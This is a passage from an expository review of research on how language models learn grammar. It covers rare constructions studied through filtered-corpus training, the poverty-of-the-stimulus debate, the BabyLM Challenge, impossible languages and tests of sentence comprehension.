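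Dentella and colleagues complained that probabilities are only numbers, which researchers then interpret as verdicts about grammar. The complaint applies to probes too, because researchers label the examples, choose the direction and interpret the result. Li and Kim have not yet shown that the network uses this direction when it predicts the next word, or that the direction is related to how the network represents phrases and clauses. When Wang and colleagues gave their base models a few worked examples and asked for a verdict in words, every model did worse than its own probe, and the smallest ones were close to chance on BLiMP. Pretraining may supply much of the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, while later training teaches the model to answer questions about it. Lupyan's preliminary finding that a little instruction tuning brings out the ability to judge would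 fit this explanation.

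## Rare constructions: generalisation or memory?

A model may prefer a grammatical sentence because it learned a general pattern, or because its training text contained that sentence or a very similar one. These two explanations are usually hard to tell apart for a model trained on trillions of words of web text. Some researchers therefore remove every example of a rare pattern from the training text, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it handles the pattern anyway.

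### Why "a beautiful five days" is a good test

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with singular nouns and numbers normally come before adjectives, as in "five beautiful days". The phrase needs an adjective ("a five days" is bad), and some adjectives work better than others. Speakers like words of quantity such as "mere" and "hefty", like "beautiful" a little less, and reject "a blue five pencils", apparently because "blue" describes each pencil separately, whereas "beautiful" can describe the five days as a whole.

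Linguists call such a pairing of a grammatical form with a meaning a construction, and they name this one after its parts: article, adjective, numeral, noun. It is rare. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 examples among the 11.5 million utterances of their training corpus, or about one in 4,700. A learner that only stored phrases could know "a beautiful five days" without knowing whether "an astonishing 200 pages" is acceptable, while one that applied the usual rule for "a" would reject both.

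### Training without the phrase

Misra and Mahowald trained small next-token models (97 million parameters) on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears. They then removed the examples they had found, repeated other sentences to keep the amount of training the same, and trained new models from scratch.

For the test they used 2,027 phrases that people had rated above 7 out of 10 and that did not occur in the corpus. Each came with four damaged versions, on the pattern of "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model was right only if it scored the good phrase above all four. The score was

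score = (1/n) · log [ P(phrase | preceding words) / P(phrase from word frequencies alone) ]

where n is the length of the phrase. Dividing by the word-frequency estimate matters here because removing sentences changes how common individual words are.

Models trained on the full corpus got about 70 percent right, and models trained without the construction got 47 percent. Predictions from counts of two-word and four-word sequences in the full corpus were never right. Two much larger base models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, got 78 and 83 percent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. That is too low, because the same good phrase is in all four comparisons. A model that scored the five phrases at random would rank it first 20 percent of the time, which is still well below 47 percent.

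Misra and Mahowald tested whether a network would learn any word order of this kind. They replaced the real phrases in the training corpus with scrambled ones such as "five beautiful a days" and tested the resulting models on the scrambled order, again against damaged versions. The models got 37 percent right on the scrambled order, which they had seen, and about 43 percent on the real construction, which they had not, so something else in English must have been supporting the real construction.

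The search program could have missed a few real examples, since it found 17 of the 18 in a final hand-checked sample. The researchers therefore replaced only 300 of the real phrases with scrambled ones, to test whether that many stray examples could teach a model a word order. The scrambled phrases made almost no difference.

Like people, the models also rated "a blue five pencils" poorly, even when trained without the construction. This suggests they had learned something about which adjectives can describe a group, not just an order of word classes.

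### What the models learned it from

Misra and Mahowald next removed the construction itself along with one kind of possible source of the knowledge at a time. Removing all 15,781 phrases such as "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect, even though they seem the obvious source, since a learner only has to swap "the" for "a".

Measure phrases mattered much more. English treats an amount as a single thing in "a few days" and in "five miles is a long way", and the corpus had 62,744 examples of these two kinds. Models trained without these examples assigned the unseen construction a 36.5 percent lower probability on average. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text reduced the probability less, so the loss of data alone cannot explain the drop.

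The frequency of adjectives after "a" or "an" also mattered. In the corpus, adjectives follow these words about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which by itself favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When the researchers evened out the two frequencies, the networks' scores fell sharply, and the scores of the tables of four-word sequences fell too. The measure phrases had no such effect on the tables. The networks therefore seem to have used both a shallow statistic and a more abstract similarity between amounts.

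These comparisons are limited because they track only the scores of the good phrases, not those of the damaged versions. If removing "a few days" lowered both sets of scores equally, the model would rate the whole family of phrases as less likely but would still prefer the good ones.

Variety in the examples also helped. The researchers split the 2,448 examples into two halves, one full of repeats such as "a great many things" and the other with many different words. Models trained with the varied half gave higher scores to new instances, except when only the numbers varied. People likewise extend a pattern more readily after hearing it with many different words.

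### Strengths and limits of deleting text

Anyone can search a public training corpus for a test sentence, but a model may have learned from a near-copy, and there are too many possible near-copies to search for. Removing the relevant sentences and retraining shows whether the model needed them. The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this method filtered corpus training and applies it to ordinary grammar, for instance by removing all sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. The models' grammatical judgments got only slightly worse. The method also works on a larger scale, and *Under the Influence* (2026) describes experiments that remove up to 5.6 billion tokens.

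A model that succeeds after a construction is deleted from its training corpus may still have had evidence from related patterns. In the main test without the construction, the corpus still contained "a few days". Misra and Mahowald removed the related patterns separately, so it is unclear how much a model would know if all of them were missing.

Researchers can also be wrong about which sentences count as evidence. According to one theory, children learn not to say "she disappeared the rabbit" because they keep hearing "she made the rabbit disappear" instead. If models learn the same way, a model trained without the "made" sentences should assign the bad ones a higher probability. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) reports that such models instead assigned them a lower probability, perhaps because seeing either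 pattern makes the other more likely.

Models do not always generalise from related sentences. *Under the Influence* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers added invented words to the training text. Models learned the grammar of a new word from sentences that showed it directly, as when "herself" refers back to it, but failed when the evidence was indirect. Familiarity may explain the contrast with "a beautiful five days", since Misra and Mahowald's models had already learned the individual words well and only had to accept a new arrangement.

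Some linguists have long argued that if people master structures they have never heard, they must have been born with knowledge of grammar. The experiments weaken this inference by showing that a general-purpose learner can learn much about one such structure from more common ones, but they don't show that children do the same. As Misra and Mahowald acknowledge, the result also fits theories in which rare structures derive from common ones by rule.

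### "Let alone": form without meaning

The evidence so far concerns only form. Construction grammar, a family of theories that treats constructions as the basic units of language, holds that people learn a construction's form and meaning together. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do too in *Unpacking Let Alone*, using the same corpus and type of network.

"Let alone" joins two phrases and places the second higher on a scale. In "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid", the scale is how unlikely Max is to eat each food. The construction has odd restrictions: it usually needs a negative, cannot join two full clauses, and sounds wrong in "It is shrimp let alone squid that Max won't eat". The corpus contained fewer than 300 examples of it.

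Scivetti and colleagues tested each restriction by breaking it in a sentence with "let alone" and making the same change in a sentence with "and". The model was right if the change lowered the score of the "let alone" sentence more. It had to be right for both orders of the two objects, so chance was 25 percent. They also tested changes that "let alone" permits, such as "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate". Here a good model should stay near 25 percent.

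| Removed before training | Needs a negative | Cannot join clauses | Resists "It is ... that" | Permitted change (ideal: 25%) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 88% | 97% | 38% | 5% |
| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 92% | 98% | 94% | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus "more than" and "less than" | 85% | 92% | 89% | 42% | 11% |
| Every "let" and every "alone" | 63% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 6% |

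Models trained without any examples of "let alone" or its closest relatives kept nearly all of their success with form. The tests are easier to pass by accident than those for "a beautiful five days", so this may not be the stronger case of generalisation it appears to be. A model needs only to treat "let alone" as less flexible than "and", which it might do with any unfamiliar phrase. Models that had never seen "let alone" penalised even the permitted change on 58 percent of items, so they were rejecting good sentences along with bad ones, which supports this explanation. Models for which "let" and "alone" were both unknown words scored 63 percent on the negative test, which cannot reflect knowledge of the construction.

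To test meaning, the researchers followed "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses" with a claim about which pair cost more. The sentence implies that the black pair did. The models were right only 4.9 percent of the time. The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, a post-trained model, and told it in the prompt that the task was about "let alone". It got 94 percent on the same material, so the items are at least solvable.

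A score of 4.9 percent is too far below the 25 percent expected from guessing to be due to chance. In the sunglasses example, the correct follow-up mentions the two pairs in reverse order. If the models were slightly biased towards keeping the original order, and more so after "let alone" than after "and", they would make consistent errors. Either way, there is no sign that the models understood the phrase, but the test was also hard, because nothing about red and black sunglasses suggests that one pair costs more than the other.

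### "The more ..., the more ..."

An earlier study, *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022), had found the same split with comparative correlatives, which are sentences such as "The longer the bake, the browner the colour". It tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so the results bear on next-token pretraining only by analogy.

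A probe trained on the models' internal states could identify comparative correlatives. It even distinguished "The harder the two cats fight" from "The harder two fight the cats", which has the same words. On varied sentences from the web, its accuracy was at least 80 percent from the middle layers on.

The test of meaning required one step of reasoning. For example, a model reads that the colder you are, the quieter you are, and the warmer you are, the louder you are. It then reads that Anna is colder than Tom and must choose whether she is quieter or louder than he is. Most accuracies were close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Weissweiler and colleagues also exchanged the adjectives so that the other answer became correct. In 99.7 percent of cases, the smallest DeBERTa kept choosing the same adjective regardless of the rule.

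The researchers tried to correct for such favourites by dividing each adjective's probability by its probability in an uninformative context. They concluded that even then, no model did clearly better than chance. That seems to understate the results of the larger RoBERTa, which scored between 69 and 78 percent on three versions of the test under one of the corrections. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (2023) also objects that the models were relatively small.

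### Do larger models understand constructions?

*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested larger, post-trained models on sentences with unusual words in familiar constructions, asking whether a second sentence followed from the first. For example, "I brushed my hair smooth" implies that brushing made the hair smooth. GPT-4o got 88 percent right, OpenAI's o1 got 90 and Llama 3 70B got 74. Giving Llama three worked examples raised its score to 91 percent, so some of its earlier errors came from misunderstanding the task.

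The models did much worse on sentences with the same form but a different meaning. "The emperor buried the scholars alive" does not mean that burying them made them alive. On these sentences, GPT-4o scored 58 percent, o1 46 and Llama 52, while people scored 83. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) attributes the errors to models giving the rarer construction the meaning of the more common one with the same form. The human score of 90 percent on the first task is a weak baseline, because the authors did the annotation themselves and revised the items until they agreed 90 percent of the time. The drop on the second set is much harder to dismiss, although the models tested date from 2024.

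The best evidence about pretraining alone comes from Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*. They replaced the coloured objects with ones that differ on an obvious scale, as in "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". They followed this with a sentence in which lifting the tiny rock was either easier or harder than lifting the huge one. Any model might rate "easier" as more likely from general knowledge, so the researchers tested whether "let alone" increased this tendency more than "or" did. They also tested "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Random guessing would score 50 percent.

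Pythia-12B, a base model, scored 96.5 percent. It also did well when the construction went against common sense, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift. An Ettin base model with only 1 billion parameters scored 92.2 percent. So models can pick up this meaning without post-training. But the test counts any shift in the right direction, however small, so a model can pass while still preferring the wrong follow-up.

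Larger models did better on average, but not always. OLMo 2 13B, trained on about 5 trillion tokens, scored 63.9 percent, far below Pythia-12B, which was trained on a small fraction of that. Nearly all the models did well on form. A 70-million-parameter Pythia scored 95.7 percent on form and 51.1 percent on meaning. Saved versions of Pythia-12B from different points in training show that it learned the form early and the meaning much later, as its knowledge of physical relations improved.

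Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues also report that models trained on human-sized datasets fail the new test, but all 36 models whose scores they list were trained on at least 3 billion tokens. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) is better evidence for the claim. It tested the meanings of nine constructions and found that small models trained on child-sized corpora scored near chance. The models had to identify, for example, who gave and who received the gift in "Anna bought Ben a gift", which does not require understanding an unusual scale.

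In the same study, GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, though it had generated the sentences itself. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still had trouble with some. Instruction tuning helped Llama with everyday patterns such as the gift sentence but made it worse at "let alone" and "the more ..., the more ...", so later training does not simply bring out more of what pretraining taught. The construction in "She kicked at the ball", where the kick may have missed, is a poor guide to any model's ability because most people chose the expected answer on only 68 percent of its items.

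A construction that is rare in a child-sized corpus can also appear very often in a large model's training. By Scivetti and colleagues' counts, Pythia's training run contained roughly 750,000 examples of "let alone", against fewer than 300 in the child-sized corpus. Pythia's success shows that next-token prediction can teach the meaning given enough examples, but not that a model can work it out from related constructions. The filtering experiments couldn't settle that question, because the models failed even when "let alone" was left in.

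Oba and Sugawara replaced familiar words with invented ones, which came closer to separating a construction's meaning from the meanings of its words. In another researcher's earlier experiment, people drew sensible conclusions about events from sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". When Llama 3.1 70B had to interpret four constructions with invented words, its accuracy dropped sharply but stayed slightly above chance. Oba and Sugawara caution that such strange sentences may make a model look less capable than it is. Still, much of Llama's success with ordinary sentences must have come from knowing the words.

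## Learning grammar from as much text as a child hears

The small networks that learned to accept "a beautiful five days" were trained on about 100 million words, while the models behind chatbots are trained on trillions. The difference matters for the long-running dispute in linguistics over whether children are born with knowledge of grammar. The main argument for inborn grammar would be much weaker if a learner without such knowledge could acquire English from as many words as a child hears, but not if it needed thousands of lifetimes' worth of text.

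### The poverty of the stimulus and the gap in data

Linguists call that argument the poverty of the stimulus, and it goes back to Chomsky. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lays it out in steps. The sentences a child hears are limited and sometimes misleading, and they fit many wrong rules as well as the right one. Nobody tells the child which sentences are wrong, such as "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Yet children reliably arrive at the same rule. The argument's conclusion is that they must start with language-specific biases that lead them to it.

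It is hard to establish that the sentences a child hears are also consistent with the wrong rules. Lan, Chemla and Katzir explain in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* why counting relevant examples in a corpus doesn't settle the question. The count may understate the evidence, because a learner can also use related sentences, or overstate it, because a learner may dismiss a handful of examples as noise. Researchers can instead train a neural network with no built-in grammar on a realistic corpus. If it learns the right rule, the corpus must have contained enough evidence for it. Failure is harder to interpret, since the network may just be a poor learner.

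Every learner needs some bias. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz cite mathematical results showing that no method can learn every computable language from every kind of data with feasible amounts of time and text. They see this as firm support for the poverty of the stimulus. The results do support part of that argument, that children can't be considering every possible rule, but they leave open whether knowledge of grammar is what restricts them. Kodner and colleagues stress that networks have biases too, which come from their design. The dispute is therefore about which kinds of bias are enough.

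Estimates of how much children hear rely heavily on Betty Hart and Todd Risley's studies of American families. Lan and colleagues take their figure of about 30,000 words a day, or 11 million a year, from these studies. Yang and colleagues list three ranges for the total by age five: 15 to 55 million words from Hart and Risley, 10 to 35 million from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, and 6 to 60 million from a 2023 article by Frank. Language models are trained on far more text. Kodner and colleagues give a figure of 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, and OLMo 2's developers report 4 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter version. If every token were a whole word, a child hearing 11 million words a year would need about 360,000 years to hear as much as that OLMo 2 model was trained on.

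Children also get things that text leaves out, such as tone of voice, gestures and the sight of what people are talking about. This makes the comparison less one-sided. But blind children also learn language, so at least sight is not essential.

### A question word and its gap

In "I know what the guide saw yesterday", "what" stands for the thing seen, and the place after "saw" where the object would go is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. The two can be far apart, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night". But "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night" is bad because the gap is inside a relative clause. Linguists call structures that block gaps in this way islands, and have long regarded them as good candidates for inborn knowledge because many languages have similar ones and children get little direct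 evidence about them.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, tested whether language models learn the link between filler and gap. They used verbs such as "devoured", which must have an object. ("Ate" would not work, because "I know that the lion ate yesterday" is fine.) Each test item has four versions:

| | Gap after the verb | Object after the verb |
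|---|---|---|
| Filler ("what") | I know what the lion devoured yesterday. | *I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |
| No filler ("that") | *I know that the lion devoured yesterday. | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |

The asterisks mark ungrammatical sentences. A model that has learned the link should find "yesterday" less surprising after "what" than after "that", since only "what" allows the object to be missing. It should find "the gazelle" more surprising after "what", which has led it to expect a gap. With S for surprisal, the two effects are:

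effect at a gap = S(yesterday | what ... devoured) − S(yesterday | that ... devoured), which should be negative

effect at an object = S(the gazelle | what ... devoured) − S(the gazelle | that ... devoured), which should be positive

In an invented example, a model gives "yesterday" a probability of 1/16 after "what" and 1/256 after "that". The surprisals are 4 and 8 bits, so the effect at the gap is −4 bits. If "the gazelle" has a probability of 1/1,024 after "what" and 1/256 after "that", the effect at the object is 10 − 8 = +2 bits. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives −6 bits, which measures how strongly the model links fillers to gaps. Each effect compares the same words in two contexts, so it doesn't matter that "yesterday" is a more common word than "gazelle". The effect at the object is usually smaller, because after "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" the gap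 can still come later, for example after "with".

Wilcox and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2, GPT-3 and two older recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. All four showed the expected pattern, with an effect of about 4 bits at a gap in one test, while a model based on counts of five-word sequences did not. The networks also kept track of the filler across several embedded clauses, as in "I know who the footman believed the countess offended at the ball". The researchers tried up to five layers. Such sentences are rare in speech to children. In a collection of about 100,000 sentences, only nine had four layers. The effects weakened with depth, and in the deepest sentences the effect at the gap was no longer clearly different from zero for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

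Inside an island, a filler should make no difference, so both effects should drop to zero. In sentences such as "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian misplaced", they shrank in all four networks but did not always disappear. The researchers also tested whether complicated clauses simply made the networks lose information about earlier words. In "The actress got mad after they insulted her performance", the networks gave "her" as high a probability as in a simpler sentence, so information about the actress was still available in the kind of clause where the filler's effects had shrunk.

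One of the recurrent networks was trained on only 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, about eight years of a child's language input by the usual estimate. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that the poverty of the stimulus argument fails for this structure. Their evidence is strong for the basic link but weaker for islands, where they counted a partial reduction as success. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used stricter scoring and found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words did not learn two of the island types.

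### Gaps that depend on other gaps

Lan and colleagues accept that networks handle simple fillers and gaps, but think the argument rests on harder cases. A gap inside a subject is normally bad, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon". Removing "you" creates a second gap and makes the sentence acceptable: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". Linguists call the gap inside the subject a parasitic gap, because it depends on the other one. Sentences with "and" behave similarly. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is fine, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it unacceptable. Katzir asserts that every English-speaking child has a solid grasp of the rule for "and".

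Lan and colleagues tested seven models on 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 sets with "and". In the direct test, a model was right if it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "annoy". A version of GPT-3 that had also had later training was right on 40.9 percent of the parasitic gaps and 71.6 percent of the sentences with "and". No other model scored above 18.1 percent on the parasitic gaps or 30.1 percent on the sentences with "and". Most models therefore gave the ungrammatical continuation a higher probability most of the time.

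However, "you" is a very common word, so a model might favour it whatever came before. A second, more lenient test measured only whether the model leaned more towards "soon" after "who" than after "that", the same kind of comparison as in the lion sentences. Nearly all scores rose, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model trained on even more text, did convincingly well. GPT-2, trained on as much text as a person would hear in 730 years, stayed below 80 percent.

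The failures could reflect weak networks or a poor corpus. To find out which, Lan and colleagues added 200 artificial sentences with the two constructions to the Wikipedia text and retrained a network. On the lenient test, its score rose from 56.7 to 97.2 percent for "and" and from 14.4 to 65.5 percent for parasitic gaps. On the direct test, it rose from 13.7 to 35.8 percent for "and" and from 1.3 to 5.3 percent for parasitic gaps. They tentatively conclude that the network could learn the patterns and that ordinary text has too few examples.

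The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences but had the same opening and many of the same final words, as in "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon". Lan and colleagues concede that a model could pass the lenient test just by associating "who" with a later "soon" and "that" with a later "you". The model could have learned this association from the added sentences, which would explain why the direct scores stayed so low. They also ran the retraining only once.

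Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, attribute GPT-2's low scores to the test sentences. For example, "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", which makes the rest of the sentence hard to follow. But when they removed the ambiguous items, GPT-2's direct score rose only from 5.6 to 7.0 percent, so the ambiguity explains little. They then had a newer model write ten clearer items, with sentences such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon". GPT-2 got six of the ten right on the direct test and eight on the lenient one. These scores are a good reason to repeat the experiment with better sentences, but ten items are too few to overturn a result based on thousands.

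*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that large models mostly rejected sentences such as "Which organization did you donate money to it because you believed in?", where "it" fills the gap that the one after "believed in" depends on. Like GPT-3's scores, this suggests that networks can acquire the pattern in some form, but it doesn't show that a child's amount of text is enough. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) bears more directly on that question. Researchers changed the internal states of a network trained on 100 million words to see which of them controlled its predictions about gaps. The network used partly shared representations for questions and for sentences such as "That book, I read", but these were highly sensitive to the particular construction and appeared only after training on far more text than a child needs.

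### Turning statements into questions

English speakers turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question by moving "will", the auxiliary of the main clause, to the front, which gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?" A child who had heard only short questions such as "Will the man leave?" might conclude that the first auxiliary moves, whichever clause it belongs to. That linear rule gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Children avoid such questions. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children older than about four and a half consistently used the rule based on structure.

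Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that less than 0.1 percent of the sentences spoken to children distinguish the two rules. But if sentences average five words, a child who hears 11 million words a year hears about 2 million sentences, so even 0.05 percent would be about 1,000 examples a year.

In 2018, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to convert statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the linear and the structural rule, and the networks learned the linear one. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same data to predict each next word, and these networks learned the structural rule. Futrell and Mahowald link the result to theories of learning in which the learner prefers the grammar that best explains all the sentences together, even if no single sentence rules out the alternative. A network trained only to convert sentences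 can do well with a shortcut, but training it to predict every word of the statement and the question puts more pressure on it to learn how clauses fit together.

This is good evidence that next-token prediction favours hierarchy under some conditions, but the text was artificial. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, and the networks did not follow the structural rule.

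Yang and colleagues tested question formation and three other classic cases. They removed the sentences that directly show the right rule from the training sets of 10 to 50 million words, much like in the deletion experiments with rare constructions, but left the 100-million-word set complete. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model preferred the good sentence; chance is 50 percent.

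| Phenomenon | Good / bad sentence | Five-word counts, 10M words | Network, 10M words | Network, 100M words | GPT-2, about 8 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 58% | 68% | 82% | 95% |
| Questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 61% | 56% | 52% | 79% |
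| Reflexives | The boy said the girl likes herself / himself | 45% | 53% | 73% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | When / Who do you wanna laugh? | 77% | 78% | 92% | 44% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the network beat chance on all four tests with only 10 million words and no direct examples. But word counts alone did better on questions and about as well on "wanna", so these two scores are no evidence that the network had learned a structural rule. The results for islands are better evidence, as are those for reflexives with a larger corpus. The network got slightly worse at questions as its training text grew, while children of three to five learn to form them. GPT-2 failed on "wanna", probably because written text rarely contains the word.

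The researchers also gave networks three kinds of built-in help: practice on nested brackets, attention guided by sentence structure, and an early preference for nearby words meant to imitate a child's short memory. This improved the networks' results on general grammar tests, but not consistently on these four phenomena. Some added bias towards structure is evidently not enough to make a network learn as children do.

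### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, researchers train the best model they can on a limited amount of text. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. The larger amount is more than a young child typically hears, and Yang and colleagues equate it with what a person has heard by early adolescence. Since 2025 the rules have allowed up to ten passes through the text, so a model in the larger track can read a billion words. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they hear and can learn from the memory. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, object that this is a substantial assumption about how children learn and that the organisers did not justify it.

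Bazin and colleagues compare the winners' results on BLiMP, the large collection of minimal pairs. The best model they list, GPT-BERT from 2024, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and only 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90 percent. Bazin and colleagues find that models generally learn much of what BLiMP tests from the first 10 million words. Wang and colleagues' base models, trained on far more text, scored 75 to 80 percent under a different scoring method. Even allowing for that difference, BLiMP seems a poor measure of what models learn from the extra trillions of words.

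The winning scores are also weak evidence about next-token prediction alone, because GPT-BERT learned partly by filling in hidden words, as BERT does. The best model trained only to predict the next word was a GPT-2 network that learned from 100 million words and scored 75 percent. Both winners in 2025 also used versions of the fill-in method. The winner of the 10-million-word track hid words more often if they were hard for it to predict.

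The 2026 edition kept the two English tracks and, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), added a multilingual one with English, Dutch and Chinese. Its tests go beyond grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists tests of world knowledge and of keeping track of objects in a story, as well as tests of whether a model's surprisals match human reading times and whether it learns words in roughly the same order as children.

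Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from these models don't refute the poverty of the stimulus argument, since no model consistently matches human scores and most do badly on the classic cases. They add that these failures don't prove that children need inborn grammar either. That seems right, though the results count against the stronger claim that current networks already learn grammar as efficiently as children.

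### Does the kind of text matter?

If adding text helps so little after 10 million words, the mix of text might matter more, but the evidence is inconsistent. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 networks got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia. The 2024 winner combined the competition's text with educational web pages and machine-written textbooks and stories, so only about 19 percent of its training text was transcribed speech. Arranging the text from simple to complex, as a child might encounter it, has not helped consistently.

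Yang and colleagues used a more varied collection of conversations with children, film subtitles, telephone calls, simple stories, books and an easy-to-read version of Wikipedia. They report that networks trained on it handled reflexives, questions and "wanna" better than networks trained on ordinary Wikipedia, and suggest that the variety of genres and sentence structures may be the reason. But in their own averages, the Wikipedia networks scored higher on questions at every size. The advantage on "wanna" is mostly due to vocabulary, and the varied text was clearly ahead on reflexives only at 100 million words.

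That comparison changes variety, vocabulary and speech at once. The share of writing also rises with size, from about a quarter of the text at up to 50 million words to 62 percent at 100 million. A fair test would hold the number of words and the share of speech constant and change only the range of sentence types. The better evidence that variety helps still comes from the small-scale experiments in which networks extended a rare construction more readily after seeing it with many different words.

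Bazin and colleagues see the weak effect of child-directed speech on networks as a sign that networks and children learn differently, because a good model of a child should respond to what a child hears. But children may not depend on such speech either, since Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn their language. The inference would be safer if researchers knew how much child-directed speech helps children.

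### Languages that people do not speak

The absence of certain kinds of language may also be evidence of human learning biases. Katzir points out that many languages share the English rule about gaps and "and", while no known language has the opposite rule, which would allow a gap in one half only. No known language has a word "gleeb" such that "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers, even though the verb "outnumber" expresses that meaning. Katzir argues that people have inborn biases that rule out such languages and that language models lack these biases.

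Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024), including Futrell and Mahowald, tested whether models prefer possible languages to impossible ones. They trained small GPT-2 networks on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions had shuffled or reversed words, and others moved the verb's agreement marker a fixed number of words to the right, so that a learner would have to count. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell argue that only two of these languages were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald reply, as they did to Bolhuis and colleagues, that all of them were.

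The result shows a bias that fits English, though the bias may not be about grammar. Futrell and Mahowald point to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict one another to be close together. Shuffling destroys this locality, so the shuffled versions should be harder for almost any learner that relies on nearby words. The counting rules are more informative because they are perfectly regular.

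Work on other languages has made the evidence less clear. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained networks on twelve languages. The networks mostly distinguished each real language from its altered versions, but could not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Later that year, Imry Ziv and colleagues, including Lan, Chemla and Katzir, tested more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one.

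Kallini and her co-author Christopher Potts now argue that researchers should ask which alterations make a language harder to learn, and why, instead of treating impossible languages as a pass-or-fail test. Katzir's examples would suit that approach better than reversed English. A language with a gap in only one half of an "and" phrase would be about as regular as English and keep related words about as close together. If networks learned it as easily as English, a preference for nearby words could not explain why no known human language works that way.

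## Who did what to whom: tests of sentence comprehension

"Ann praised Ben" and "Ben praised Ann" are both grammatical, so a test of grammaticality can't show whether a model can identify who did the praising. Much of grammar exists to convey this information. Readers use word order, verb forms and small words such as "by" to work out who acted and who was acted on. The direct test is to ask the model a question about the sentence.

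### Forty questions about kissing and deceiving

When Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked chatbots to judge grammar, critics objected that talking about grammar is a skill of its own. In a follow-up with two other researchers, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024), they asked about content instead. They used 40 items, each a short text with a question. One text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The items name three or five people and use common verbs, without pronouns or negation. The right answer is "yes" for half of the items and "no" for the rest.

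Seven chatbots answered every question three times freely and three times with an instruction to use one word. They included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Gemini, and Llama-2-70B-chat. This produced 1,680 answers, and 400 English speakers supplied another 24,000. (The abstract gives the total as 26,680, which seems to be a slip for 25,680.)

People answered correctly about 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored 83 percent, and Llama and Falcon scored 66 percent. The other four models scored at or below chance. As a group, the models did not perform significantly differently from chance.

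That average combines two kinds of answer on which chatbots performed very differently. Converted into percentages, the published regression coefficients imply that a typical chatbot is correct about 44 percent of the time on free answers and 69 percent on one-word answers, while a typical person is correct about 95 percent of the time on both. The conclusion that chatbots perform at chance therefore depends heavily on the free answers, for which someone had to decide what counted as correct.

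The models were not guessing, either. Even Bard, the least consistent model, gave the same answer all three times on 66 percent of items, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin flips. To answer the objection that the best model should represent the group, the researchers compared GPT-4 with the 51 people who made no mistakes. But the other 349 participants made at least one mistake, so most speakers would fail that standard too.

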